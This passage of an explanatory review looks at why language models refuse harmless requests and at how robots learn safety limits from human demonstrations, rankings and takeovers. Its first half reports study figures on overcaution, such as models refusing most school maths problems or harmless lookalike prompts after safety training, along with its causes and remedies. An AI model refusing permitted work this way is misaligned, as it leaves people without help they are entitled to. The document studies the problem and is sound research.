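To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated answers of known quality for each prompt, such as an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with forbidden content. Whenever answer $a$ should rank above answer $b$, the fitting procedure adds a loss of

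$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,a)\big)$$

This loss is zero only when the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a correct answer to the Python question at 2.0 and a polite refusal at 1.8. The lead is 0.2, so the loss is 0.8. A weight of −0.8 on "the answer refuses" lowers the refusal's score to 1.0 and removes the loss. The weight now penalizes needless refusals of requests like this one, whereas before, raters could choose a refusal without penalty.

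People still use their discretion when they write the rules, sort the requests and choose the grader, and these choices can move the boundary even if no rater is nervous. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. Their largest grader judged 94 per cent of the propositions correctly and their smallest 44 per cent, and models trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests. An automatic system sorted the training prompts, and people agreed with only 85 per cent of the ones it marked as safe to answer. Changing the ratio of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer also reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

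Mu and colleagues compared three large models. Researchers judged the answers for the first two columns without knowing which model had written them. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates. The last column comes from an automated check of answers to 790 real user prompts that a filter had marked as unsafe.

| Training | Answers with forbidden content | Safe requests refused | Combined score | Forbidden content on unsafe user prompts |
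|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 95.8 | 30.7% |
| Human safety ratings | 0% | 15.3% | 91.7 | 0.2% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 97.1 | 4.0% |

The model with no safety training has a higher combined score than the model trained on human ratings, although nearly a third of its answers to the unsafe user prompts contained forbidden content. The score weights a harmful answer and a needless refusal equally. If safe and unsafe requests are equally common, the rule-based model beats the model trained on human ratings only when a harmful answer is counted as less than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. Many developers would weight harmful answers more heavily than that for some topics.

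Over-refusal rates also depend on the test. On XSTest, a public collection of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, the human-feedback model refused only 4.5 per cent and the rule-based model 0.5 per cent.

The results also can't separate the effect of human caution from that of the training method, because the two methods differ both in who judged the answers and in how the judgments reached the language model. Human ratings passed through a reward model, which could learn the wrong pattern from an unbalanced set, while the rules affected training directly. In a further test with smaller models, Mu and colleagues kept the reward model trained on human ratings and added the rules to it. Over-refusal fell by 16 percentage points, so a developer with cautious ratings can correct much of their effect without collecting new ones.

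### Raters who contradict themselves

Unstable judgments may push the boundary the other way. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They compared each person's ratings of pairs of similar prompts and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. The typical rater was inconsistent on more than a third of these pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

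The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, average harm ratings rose and the majority verdict changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it in advance. Taken at face value, these findings mean that counting every rater equally produces a more permissive boundary than the more consistent raters would set.

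But consistent raters can still be inaccurate. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and anyone who rates near the top of the scale has little room to vary. Part of the link between consistency and severity could therefore come from the scale's upper limit, and filtering for consistency could keep the most cautious raters as well as the most careful ones.

Random answers can also make dangerous prompts look milder, even when no rater is lenient. Suppose a quarter of raters pick numbers at random, averaging 50. A prompt that everyone else rates 90 then averages 80, and one that they rate 10 averages 20. A model trained on these averages could refuse too few dangerous requests and too many harmless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, which makes random answering a less likely explanation but does not rule it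 out.

The 13 points also cannot be converted into a refusal rate, because the participants rated prompts, whereas preference training usually relies on comparisons between answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or downweighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

### Over-refusal without a cautious rater

Raters may not be the main cause of over-refusal. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) produced it without human comparisons in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They fine-tuned three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers, plus 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. The two larger models responded safely to more than 90 per cent of toxic test prompts. But refusal rates for harmless prompts that looked toxic also rose above 20 per cent, even though every refusal in the safety data answered a toxic prompt.

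The cause is that a model uses the same internal weights for every prompt. A training step that makes it more likely to refuse prompt $x$ also changes how likely it is to refuse another prompt $x'$, by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\text{refuse} \mid x') \approx \eta\; g(x')\cdot g(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $g(x)$ is the gradient, the direction in which moving the weights makes refusal of $x$ more likely. If the gradients for two prompts point in similar directions, teaching the model to refuse one also teaches it to refuse the other.

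Lu and colleagues measured this similarity for 25 toxic prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity was particularly high between the toxic prompts and the lookalikes, and it stayed fairly stable throughout safety training, so the training taught the models to refuse without teaching them to tell the two groups apart.

Training a model to refuse toxic prompts can also make it refuse harmless prompts that resemble them. Suppose a model starts with a 0.1 per cent chance of refusing any prompt, and training raises the log-odds of refusing toxic ones by 10. If the increase is 60 per cent as large for the harmless lookalikes and 20 per cent as large for ordinary prompts, the model will refuse 96 per cent of toxic prompts, 29 per cent of lookalikes and 0.7 per cent of ordinary prompts. The model can therefore seem overcautious even if nobody whose judgments it learned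 from was.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the spread by removing only the harm from harmful training prompts. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help getting documents from a cabinet legally. They call what remains a *refusal trigger*. A version of Llama 3 without built-in refusals refused 4 per cent of the triggers before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone.

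When they added ordinary examples and gave them four-fifths of the weight, the model still refused 71 per cent of the triggers, and 45 per cent of loose paraphrases that left out several of the original details. The less a request resembled the harmful training prompts, the less often the model refused it, as Lu and colleagues' explanation predicts.

### Teaching the difference

Both groups' remedies supply what the storeroom recordings lacked, namely acceptable examples close to the limit. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general instructions in the training mix with 248 harmless requests made from the refusal triggers, each paired with a helpful answer. The results for the Llama 3 model were:

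| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| General user requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Hard harmless lookalikes refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

A model that refuses 96 per cent of school maths problems almost certainly did not learn this from people who think arithmetic is dangerous. However, how far refusals spread depends on the training recipe. Lu and colleagues used a similar number of general examples, but their models kept most of their ability to answer ordinary questions.

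The matched examples did not restore the original behaviour, since the model still refused more than half of the hardest lookalikes. They also made the model less safe, raising the share of harmful requests that got past it from 1 to 8 per cent with imitation learning and from 8 to 25 per cent with reinforcement learning. Xue and colleagues measured refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so these figures include unhelpful replies that lacked those phrases.

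The examples had to be close to the harmful ones to work well. When Xue and colleagues trained on looser paraphrases of the triggers, refusals of general requests rose from 21 per cent to between 55 and 60 per cent, while the share of harmful requests that got through fell from 8 to about 4 per cent. A developer can therefore move the boundary by changing how closely the examples resemble the harmful ones, but in these tests the more helpful models were also less safe.

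Lu and colleagues instead separate the two groups before safety training begins. Their *contrastive* stage uses 500 toxic prompts and 250 harmless lookalikes. It trains the model to represent prompts from the same group similarly at a middle layer and prompts from different groups differently, and it adjusts most strongly for the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. The later layers stay fixed, and ordinary safety training follows. Lu and colleagues prove, under assumptions such as approximately linear behaviour, that separating the representations also lowers an upper bound on the gradient similarity that spreads refusal.

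On OR-Bench, a public test of harmless lookalikes, the contrastive stage raised the share of prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 34 to 71 per cent. Its rate of safe responses to toxic prompts fell only from 95 to 94 per cent. Adding the same 250 lookalikes directly to the safety training raised the share answered only to 53 per cent, so training on them in a separate stage helped. For Llama-3-8B, the share answered rose from 59 to 85 per cent, while the rate of safe responses fell from 93 to 91 per cent. Gains on XSTest were also large, but they are weaker evidence because the 250 training lookalikes came from that test.

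The method reduced performance on some other tests. When another language model compared answers to general prompts, it preferred those from the contrastive version of Qwen2.5-7B only 46 per cent of the time. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45 to 39 per cent. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Lu and colleagues say that larger ones still need testing.

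### The first words of a refusal

The wording of refusals in the training data matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each training refusal into a stock statement, such as an apology and a declaration that the model cannot help, and a reason for refusing. They then trained models on different combinations, using the same 256 harmful prompts each time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

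| Response to harmful training prompts | Harmless lookalikes answered (XSTest) | Harmless lookalikes answered (OKTest) | Malicious requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% |
| Reason, then stock statement | 60% | 54% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 6% |
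| Reason that names the request | 80% | 72% | 5% |

Every version trained the model not to help with the same harmful requests, yet removing the stock opening nearly doubled the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered. A friendly opening, which expresses no caution, did almost as much damage as an apology. A fixed opening gives the model an easy pattern to learn, in which alarming words in the prompt lead to the same first words in the reply. To write a reason that fits the request, the model has to use more of the request's content.

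Kim and Kim tested this explanation by adding the stock statement only to the roughly 51 training responses whose prompts contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 per cent of harmless questions containing it, such as questions about photography, compared with 88 per cent for the model trained on reasons alone. Questions about drugs and killing were hardly affected. But whichever word they chose, the model answered at most 42 per cent of harmless questions about money, down from 60 per cent, so the damage sometimes extended beyond the chosen word.

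The benefit also came with a small loss of safety. With Mistral-7B, replacing the stock statement and reason with a reason that names the request raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 49 to 83 per cent, but it also raised the share of malicious requests answered from 0 to 8 per cent. On four sets of prompts designed to bypass safety training, models trained on reasons alone did about as well as those trained on full refusals.

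### What remains for human caution to explain

The 2026 experiments show that over-refusal can arise without cautious raters, but they do not rule out that cautious raters contribute to it. GPT-4o, which wrote Lu and colleagues' refusals, may have learned habits from human feedback. Commercial training also mixes human and machine-generated data. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained on two collections of human preferences and machine-generated safety data. If a model trained this way refuses too much, researchers cannot tell from its refusals alone which source was responsible.

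None of the experiments above directly tested the effect of letting raters choose needless refusals without penalty. Such a test would give two groups of raters the same prompts and answers, with equal numbers of refusals, and penalize only one group for choosing a needless refusal. Any difference between the models trained on the two groups' choices would measure that effect.

Another possible human source is *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing. Refusing is a way of doing nothing, so raters with this bias might reward it. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did, and a second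 study with 490 people had the same result. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models also showed the bias in more naturalistic cases, but the people did not.

Copying alone would not make models more biased than the people they learned from. Preference training could amplify a mild bias, just as it turns a three-in-four preference into near-certain refusal, but amplification would not explain bias where people show none.

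Some apparent caution may also be a tendency to answer "no". Cheung and colleagues found this tendency in moral dilemmas for all the models they tested except GPT-4o, so rephrasing a question could reverse the advice even when the physical action stayed the same. If a model answers "no" both to stopping a treatment and to continuing it, its answers do not consistently favor the safer course.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgments do not hold up. If a model seems to prefer inaction, its developer should therefore check whether the preference persists when the question is reworded and the options are relabeled before blaming cautious raters.

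## Finding the boundary with questions, corrections and stated uncertainty

Rewording a dilemma is an easy way to check whether a model really prefers inaction. A learner that chooses its own questions can test a person's limits in a similar way. Pooled tasks, retimed recordings and rule-based rewards each correct part of a learned boundary, but none of them shows whether a worker who always passes at 40 centimetres could safely pass at 15. Other methods are designed to get that evidence from demonstrations at chosen places, rankings of good and bad attempts, and the moments when a supervisor takes over.

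### Choosing where the next demonstration goes

In December 2025 Qiu and colleagues published a method called active constraint learning. It represents the unknown limit with a function $g$ that is negative where the robot may go, positive where it may not, and zero on the boundary. The learner estimates $g$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $s(x)$ at every point $x$.

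In each round, the learner uses the KKT conditions to find where the paths demonstrated so far press against a limit, and fits $g$ to be zero at those points. It then draws several versions of the boundary that all fit these points. On each version, it finds the point where the Gaussian process is least certain and picks a start and a goal that should make the next path touch the real boundary near that point. The demonstrator travels from the start to the goal, and the learner adds the new path to the data for the next round.

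Suppose a round pillar stands on an open floor and every recorded path has passed it on the left. The learner is least certain about the right side, so it places the start and goal where that side of the pillar just blocks the straight line between them. Anyone who wants a short path will then pass close to the pillar's right side. This arrangement can fail if the boundary curves inwards, like an alcove, so the method also tries a second start and goal on a line at right angles to the estimated boundary.

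The start and goal must also be probably safe, which means that

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu(x)}{s(x)}\right) \ge \beta$$

The left side is the estimated probability that the robot is allowed to be at $x$. Qiu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.55 for most points and to 0.3 for one kind of starting point, so some starts could have a 70 per cent chance of lying inside the obstacle. Starting there does no damage in a simulator, but in a real storeroom an engineer would want a much higher threshold. That would move the points away from the boundary and make the paths less likely to touch it.

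The active method beat randomly chosen starts and goals in every reported comparison. On the three obstacle shapes, the random baseline scored between 94.9 and 99.1 per cent, while the active method scored 99.96, 100 and 99.6 per cent. On the hardest shape, errors fell from about 1 point in 20 to fewer than 1 in 200. For a simulated quadcopter, accuracy rose from 94.2 to 99.2 per cent.

These demonstrations came from a program that minimises distance travelled and so goes right up to the obstacle. A person might instead always stay 25 centimetres from a pillar with a 50-centimetre radius. Every path would then follow the edge of a circle with a 75-centimetre radius, and the learner would take that circle for the boundary. The inferred forbidden area would be 2.25 times the area of the pillar. Better-chosen questions would only help the learner find the wrong circle sooner, and its stated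 uncertainty would shrink as if the circle were the pillar's surface.

Other questions could reveal the margin. As with the squeeze past the trolley, the engineer could give the person a reason to go closer, such as having to reach a box 10 centimetres from the pillar. The published method would probably not generate this question, because once it assigns high probability to the larger circle, a goal inside that circle fails the probability test.

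The engineer could also change the penalty for leaving room. By the storeroom formula, a worker who keeps 27 centimetres when the penalty is 1 unit per centimetre should keep about 17 when it is 10. A worker who keeps 27 regardless of the penalty may be following a habit or a rule, or may know something about the shelf that the engineer doesn't.

### Ranking good and bad attempts

Demonstrations of good work usually contain no examples of going too far. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) supply such examples and ask a person to sort attempts into groups such as good, bad and very bad. Every attempt in a better group then counts as preferred to every attempt in a worse one, so two groups of 100 attempts yield 10,000 comparisons.

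Ordinary comparisons show which attempt is better but not by how much. A person might reject both a close pass and a collision every time, although the first is merely unpleasant. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore let the person say how the gaps between groups compare, for example that very bad attempts are four times as far below bad ones as bad ones are below good ones. Apart from a scaling factor, the probability that attempt $i$ beats attempt $j$ becomes

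$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\bar r_i - m}}{e^{\bar r_i - m} + e^{\bar r_j}}$$

where $\bar r$ is an attempt's average reward per step, including penalties, and $m$ is larger for groups that should be further apart. If $m$ is zero, a reward gap of 2.2 makes the preference 90 per cent likely. At 2.9, one of the values they used, the gap has to be 5.1. The learner tries random changes to the constraints and their penalties, and favours those that make the rankings more probable.

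In two simulated running tasks, the hidden limits lay 8 and 10 units along a track. Learning from 100 good and 100 bad runs gave typical errors of about 0.3 and 0.4 units. Another method learned from 200 good runs, including some that broke the limit, and was off by about 8.4 and 10.2 units. It placed the limit near the starting line, which ruled out almost all of the permitted track.

Somebody has to produce the bad attempts, which is easy in a simulator but not at a real dock edge. The runs also came from trained programs, so the experiment can't show how people would classify a pass at 20 centimetres. A worker who stays 40 centimetres away when steering might approve a replay of a pass at 20, because judging a pass takes no steering skill. Rankings would then remove any extra margin the worker had left to allow for unsteady steering. But some of the students in Basu and colleagues' study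 wanted more room as passengers than they had left as drivers, so rankings could also widen the margin.

Rankings from several people also reflect their tastes. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned ranking matches that group's exactly. The required share is never less than half, and it depends on how far apart the group ranks the attempts that people disagree about. If there are 100 attempts and the group ranks at least 50 others between any disputed pair, the required share is about two-thirds.

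### When a supervisor takes over

A robot that acts on its own may go closer to a limit than a person would steer it. If a supervisor then takes over, the timing seems to mark where acceptable behaviour ends, but it also depends on how nervous the supervisor is and how quickly they react.

Suppose the robot drifts towards the shelf, and the worker wants to stop it at 30 centimetres but needs 0.75 seconds to react. At 20 centimetres a second, the robot is 15 centimetres away when the worker takes over. At 40 centimetres a second, it is already touching the shelf. In general, the takeover distance is $d - vt$, where $d$ is the intended distance, $v$ the speed and $t$ the delay. Takeovers at several speeds would let a learner estimate $d$ and $t$ separately, provided that the worker's delay is constant and they don't anticipate the drift. The estimate of $d$ would still include any excess caution.

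In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same recordings of a robot exploring four simulated tunnels, and each person could intervene once per tunnel. Novices stepped in earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The novices' help did not significantly increase the area that the robot explored, and in one tunnel the robot did better alone than with human help. A learner that treated the novices' takeovers as limits would avoid situations that the robot could have handled. But the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because only five participants were experienced and the significance test apparently treated all 108 decisions as independent, although each person made four.

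A supervisor's opinion of the robot also affects when they intervene, though researchers disagree about the direction. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, report from an earlier study of their own that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seemed more competent. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, expect trust to make people wait longer. In the model that *MILE* (2025) proposes, people take over only to prevent large mistakes if doing so is difficult, but may do it constantly if it takes no effort.

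Some takeovers may have little to do with danger. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded about 200,000 time steps in which eight people supervised a simulated robot. The robot's latest action was about as good when people took over as when they didn't, but takeovers tended to follow periods when the robot had stopped making progress. A learner that treated each takeover as a prohibition could therefore ban harmless places where the robot had merely stalled.

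The corrections were also worse than ordinary demonstrations, so Teegavarapu and colleagues treat them as suggestions. Their method gives the robot a bonus for corrective actions, but keeps the bonus from raising the value of earlier states, because otherwise the robot would learn to repeat the mistakes that led to takeovers. Its success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of rival methods. However, the tasks rewarded only success, and people may time their takeovers differently when the robot is heading for a drop.

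An AI learns less from a late takeover than from a prompt one. A supervisor who grabs the wheel just before a crash shows how to avoid the crash but not how to stay on course. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on three equally large sets of interventions that differed in delay. Its termination figure, where lower is better, was 2.14 after prompt interventions, 4.33 after average ones and 6.69 after late ones.

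Ignoring supervisors' reaction delay can also make a boundary too loose. In a highway simulation with human supervisors, Zhu and colleagues tested an older method that treats any driving that happened well before a takeover as good. If the supervisor reacted late, some of that driving may already have been going wrong. The resulting car was the fastest in the main comparison, and every one of its test runs ended in a crash or another serious driving failure.

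In their remedy, supervisors rate how late each takeover was on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. If a patient supervisor took over in one stretch, and an equally or less patient one let another stretch pass, the learner infers that the first stretch was worse. With this information, 34 per cent of highway runs ended in failure, compared with 85 per cent for plain imitation of the corrections. The figure was 58 per cent when the researchers used their planned delays instead of the supervisors' ratings. At a simulated junction, the failure rate fell much less, from 45 to 40 per cent.

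The timing of a correction may be more useful for learning what a person wants than for learning where a limit lies. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, knowing when someone corrected a robot arm helped the learner guess the goal early but did little to improve its estimate of precise constraints.

### How much room to leave when the limit is uncertain

Even after questions and corrections, the engineer usually has a range of plausible limits, and the robot needs one number. Suppose the robot shares an aisle with people on foot. Let $L$ be the width, in decimetres, that it can use before it gets in their way, and let $x$ be the width that the engineer allows. Each decimetre left unused costs 1 unit, and each decimetre too many costs $k$ units. The average cost is

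$$\mathbb{E}[\max(L-x,0)] + k\,\mathbb{E}[\max(x-L,0)]$$

Allowing slightly more width saves 1 unit per decimetre if the true limit is still further out, and costs $k$ units per decimetre if the robot has already passed it. The best $x$ balances the two:

$$P(L > x) = k\,P(L < x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(L < x) = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

If overstepping by one decimetre is 19 times as bad as stopping one decimetre short, the engineer should choose the 5th percentile of beliefs about the limit. For a bell curve with a mean of 10 decimetres and a standard deviation of 3, the 5th percentile is $10 - 1.645 \times 3$, or about 5.1. If better evidence cuts the standard deviation to 1, the 5th percentile rises to about 8.4. The robot can then go more than 3 decimetres further, while the chance of overstepping stays at 5 per cent.

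| Cost of overstepping, relative to stopping short | Percentile to choose | Width if the standard deviation is 3 | Width if it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 25th | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| 19 | 5th | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| 99 | 1st | 3.0 | 7.7 |

The calculation also shows when questions are worth asking. At a cost ratio of 19, the best choice costs an average of about 6.2 units per trip with the wider spread and 2.1 with the narrower one. Questions that narrow the spread this much are worth asking if they cost less than about 4.1 units for each trip the robot will make.

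New evidence can also move the mean. If it showed that the limit was probably near 6, with a standard deviation of 1, the best width would be about 4.4, which is narrower than before.

The rule can't correct beliefs that are wrong to begin with. Suppose the true limit is 13 decimetres but every demonstrator stayed 3 decimetres inside it. The learner's beliefs will centre on 10, and more demonstrations will bring the allowed width closer to 10 but never past it. Until the width gets close to 10, the percentile adds a second margin to the one the demonstrators kept.

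The rule also applies only when the harm grows in proportion to the distance. At a dock edge, going 1 centimetre too far can be as bad as going 10. The engineer then needs a calculation that treats every failure as equally bad, like the one for hitting the shelf.

### Asking for a limit at a chosen confidence

Several methods for learning constraints estimate a range of possible limits but use only the average, which may be less strict than the true limit. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the user choose a confidence level. At 90 per cent, the learned limit should have at least a 90 per cent chance of being at least as strict as the true one.

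In their driving example, the learner estimates what fraction of people would call a given trip safe and represents its uncertainty with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. With 9 safe cases and 1 unsafe case, the most likely fraction is 90 per cent, but at a confidence level of 90 per cent the learner uses the 10th percentile, which is 69 per cent. With 90 safe cases and 10 unsafe ones, the most likely fraction is the same, but the 10th percentile rises to 85 per cent. More evidence therefore loosens the limit at the same confidence level, as it does in the aisle.

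The researchers tested the method on five simulated machines and on two highway tasks built from recordings of human drivers. At 70 per cent confidence, the violation rate fell below 30 per cent on four of the five machines. At 80 per cent confidence, a simulated walker earned more reward as the number of demonstrations grew from 100 to 300, and its violation rate still fell below 20 per cent. When the number of demonstrations was fixed, raising the confidence level reduced both violations and reward.

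Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues treat these violation rates as confirming the chosen confidence level, but the two are different quantities. The confidence level is the chance that the learned limit is strict enough, while the violation rate is the chance that a trip breaks the true limit.

They found that confidence levels of 70 to 80 per cent gave the best balance between violations and reward. By the percentile rule, those levels suit a task in which overstepping is only 2.3 to 4 times as bad as stopping short, and that ratio is too low for much dangerous machinery. The confidence also depends only on how much data the learner has, so a hundred overcautious passes would raise it too.

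In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson propose a way to apply a chosen probability to a robot's whole plan. Like their earlier method, this one keeps every limit that fits the demonstrations, but it looks for a path that is safe under, say, 95 per cent of those limits. The robot can then move even where no path is certain to be safe, and it revises its estimate of the limits as its sensors detect obstacles along the way.

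This revision can fail when the demonstrator is cautious, because the KKT conditions may rule out the true limit. Later measurements cannot restore it unless the engineer allowed enough tolerance at the start.

### Forty human demonstrations per task

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) avoid estimating a limit at all. Their method uses Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward that follows each action. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi$ that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones, and the reward for each step is, in outline,

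$$R = \phi\, r + (1-\phi)\ln\phi$$

where $r$ is the ordinary task reward. In a familiar state, with $\phi$ at 0.9, the robot keeps 90 per cent of the reward and loses only 0.01. In an unfamiliar one, with $\phi$ at 0.1, it keeps 10 per cent and loses 2.07. The method also discourages the learner from valuing an unfamiliar state above a matched demonstrated one, so that a large reward cannot easily lure the robot into unknown territory.

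They recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, with people steering by keyboard. Each cell below gives the average reward, then the safety cost:

| Task | Their method | Similar learner with no safety term | Human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 5.3; 34 | 27.5; 49 | 11.4; 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 27.1; 29 | 58.8; 392 | 24.3; 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | −3.8; 70 | 19.5; 299 | 14.1; 0 |
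| Push an object with a car | −0.6; 57 | 1.5; 245 | 7.5; 0 |

The method cut the safety cost by 30 to about 92 per cent. An older constraint method had a lower safety cost on three of the tasks, but its reward fell much further on both car tasks, to −14.1 and −9.1.

The human demonstrators committed no safety violations, and on three of the four tasks they earned more reward than the robot that learned from them. Human caution therefore can't explain the robot's violations or its lower reward on those tasks, so both come from the learning method. The method treats familiarity as a sign of safety, but many safe situations don't appear in the 40 recordings.

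### When a margin contains knowledge

Narrowing a margin can be a mistake if the person kept it for a reason that the learner cannot observe. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues assume that people follow too many constraints for anyone to specify completely, and Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that experts may be unable to put theirs into words. The storeroom worker may stay 40 centimetres from the shelf because people sometimes step out from behind it, or because the shelf sways when a forklift passes. If the robot's sensors detect only a solid shelf, 25 of those centimetres look unnecessary. The worker's distance may be the only evidence of the hazard in the data, and an engineer who narrows the margin discards that evidence.

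The recordings can't settle the matter because they don't include people's reasons. A wider boundary also isn't always better. In Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study, the people who knew the robot best waited longer than the novices.

An engineer can respond by testing the margin where mistakes do little harm and can be undone. The robot could pass the shelf at 35 centimetres, then 30, and so on, moving slowly, with empty boxes on the shelf and nobody in the aisle. If the shelf sways into its path, the engineer has found the reason for the margin and damaged only a few boxes. If nothing goes wrong, the engineer has some grounds for moving the limit. Asking the worker first would be even easier and wouldn't risk any damage.

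But a test reveals only the hazards present while it runs, so a test in an empty aisle won't include anyone stepping out from behind the shelf. If the engineer tests during normal work instead, a rare hazard can easily stay hidden. If someone steps out once in 500 passes, a run of 100 test passes would encounter nobody 82 per cent of the time. The engineer would need about 1,500 passes without incident to be 95 per cent confident that the hazard is rarer than 1 in 500, and each of those passes would expose people to it.

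The dock edge is different because the first mistake there could destroy the robot. A padded copy of the edge would show whether the robot can stop in time, but not whether the real edge is slippery when it rains.

Language models raise the same problem. A developer can safely test whether a model should answer questions about killing a Python process, because a bad answer wastes a few minutes. Testing with real users whether refusals about dangerous pathogens are too strict is riskier, because the developer cannot take an answer back and may never find out what the reader did with it.
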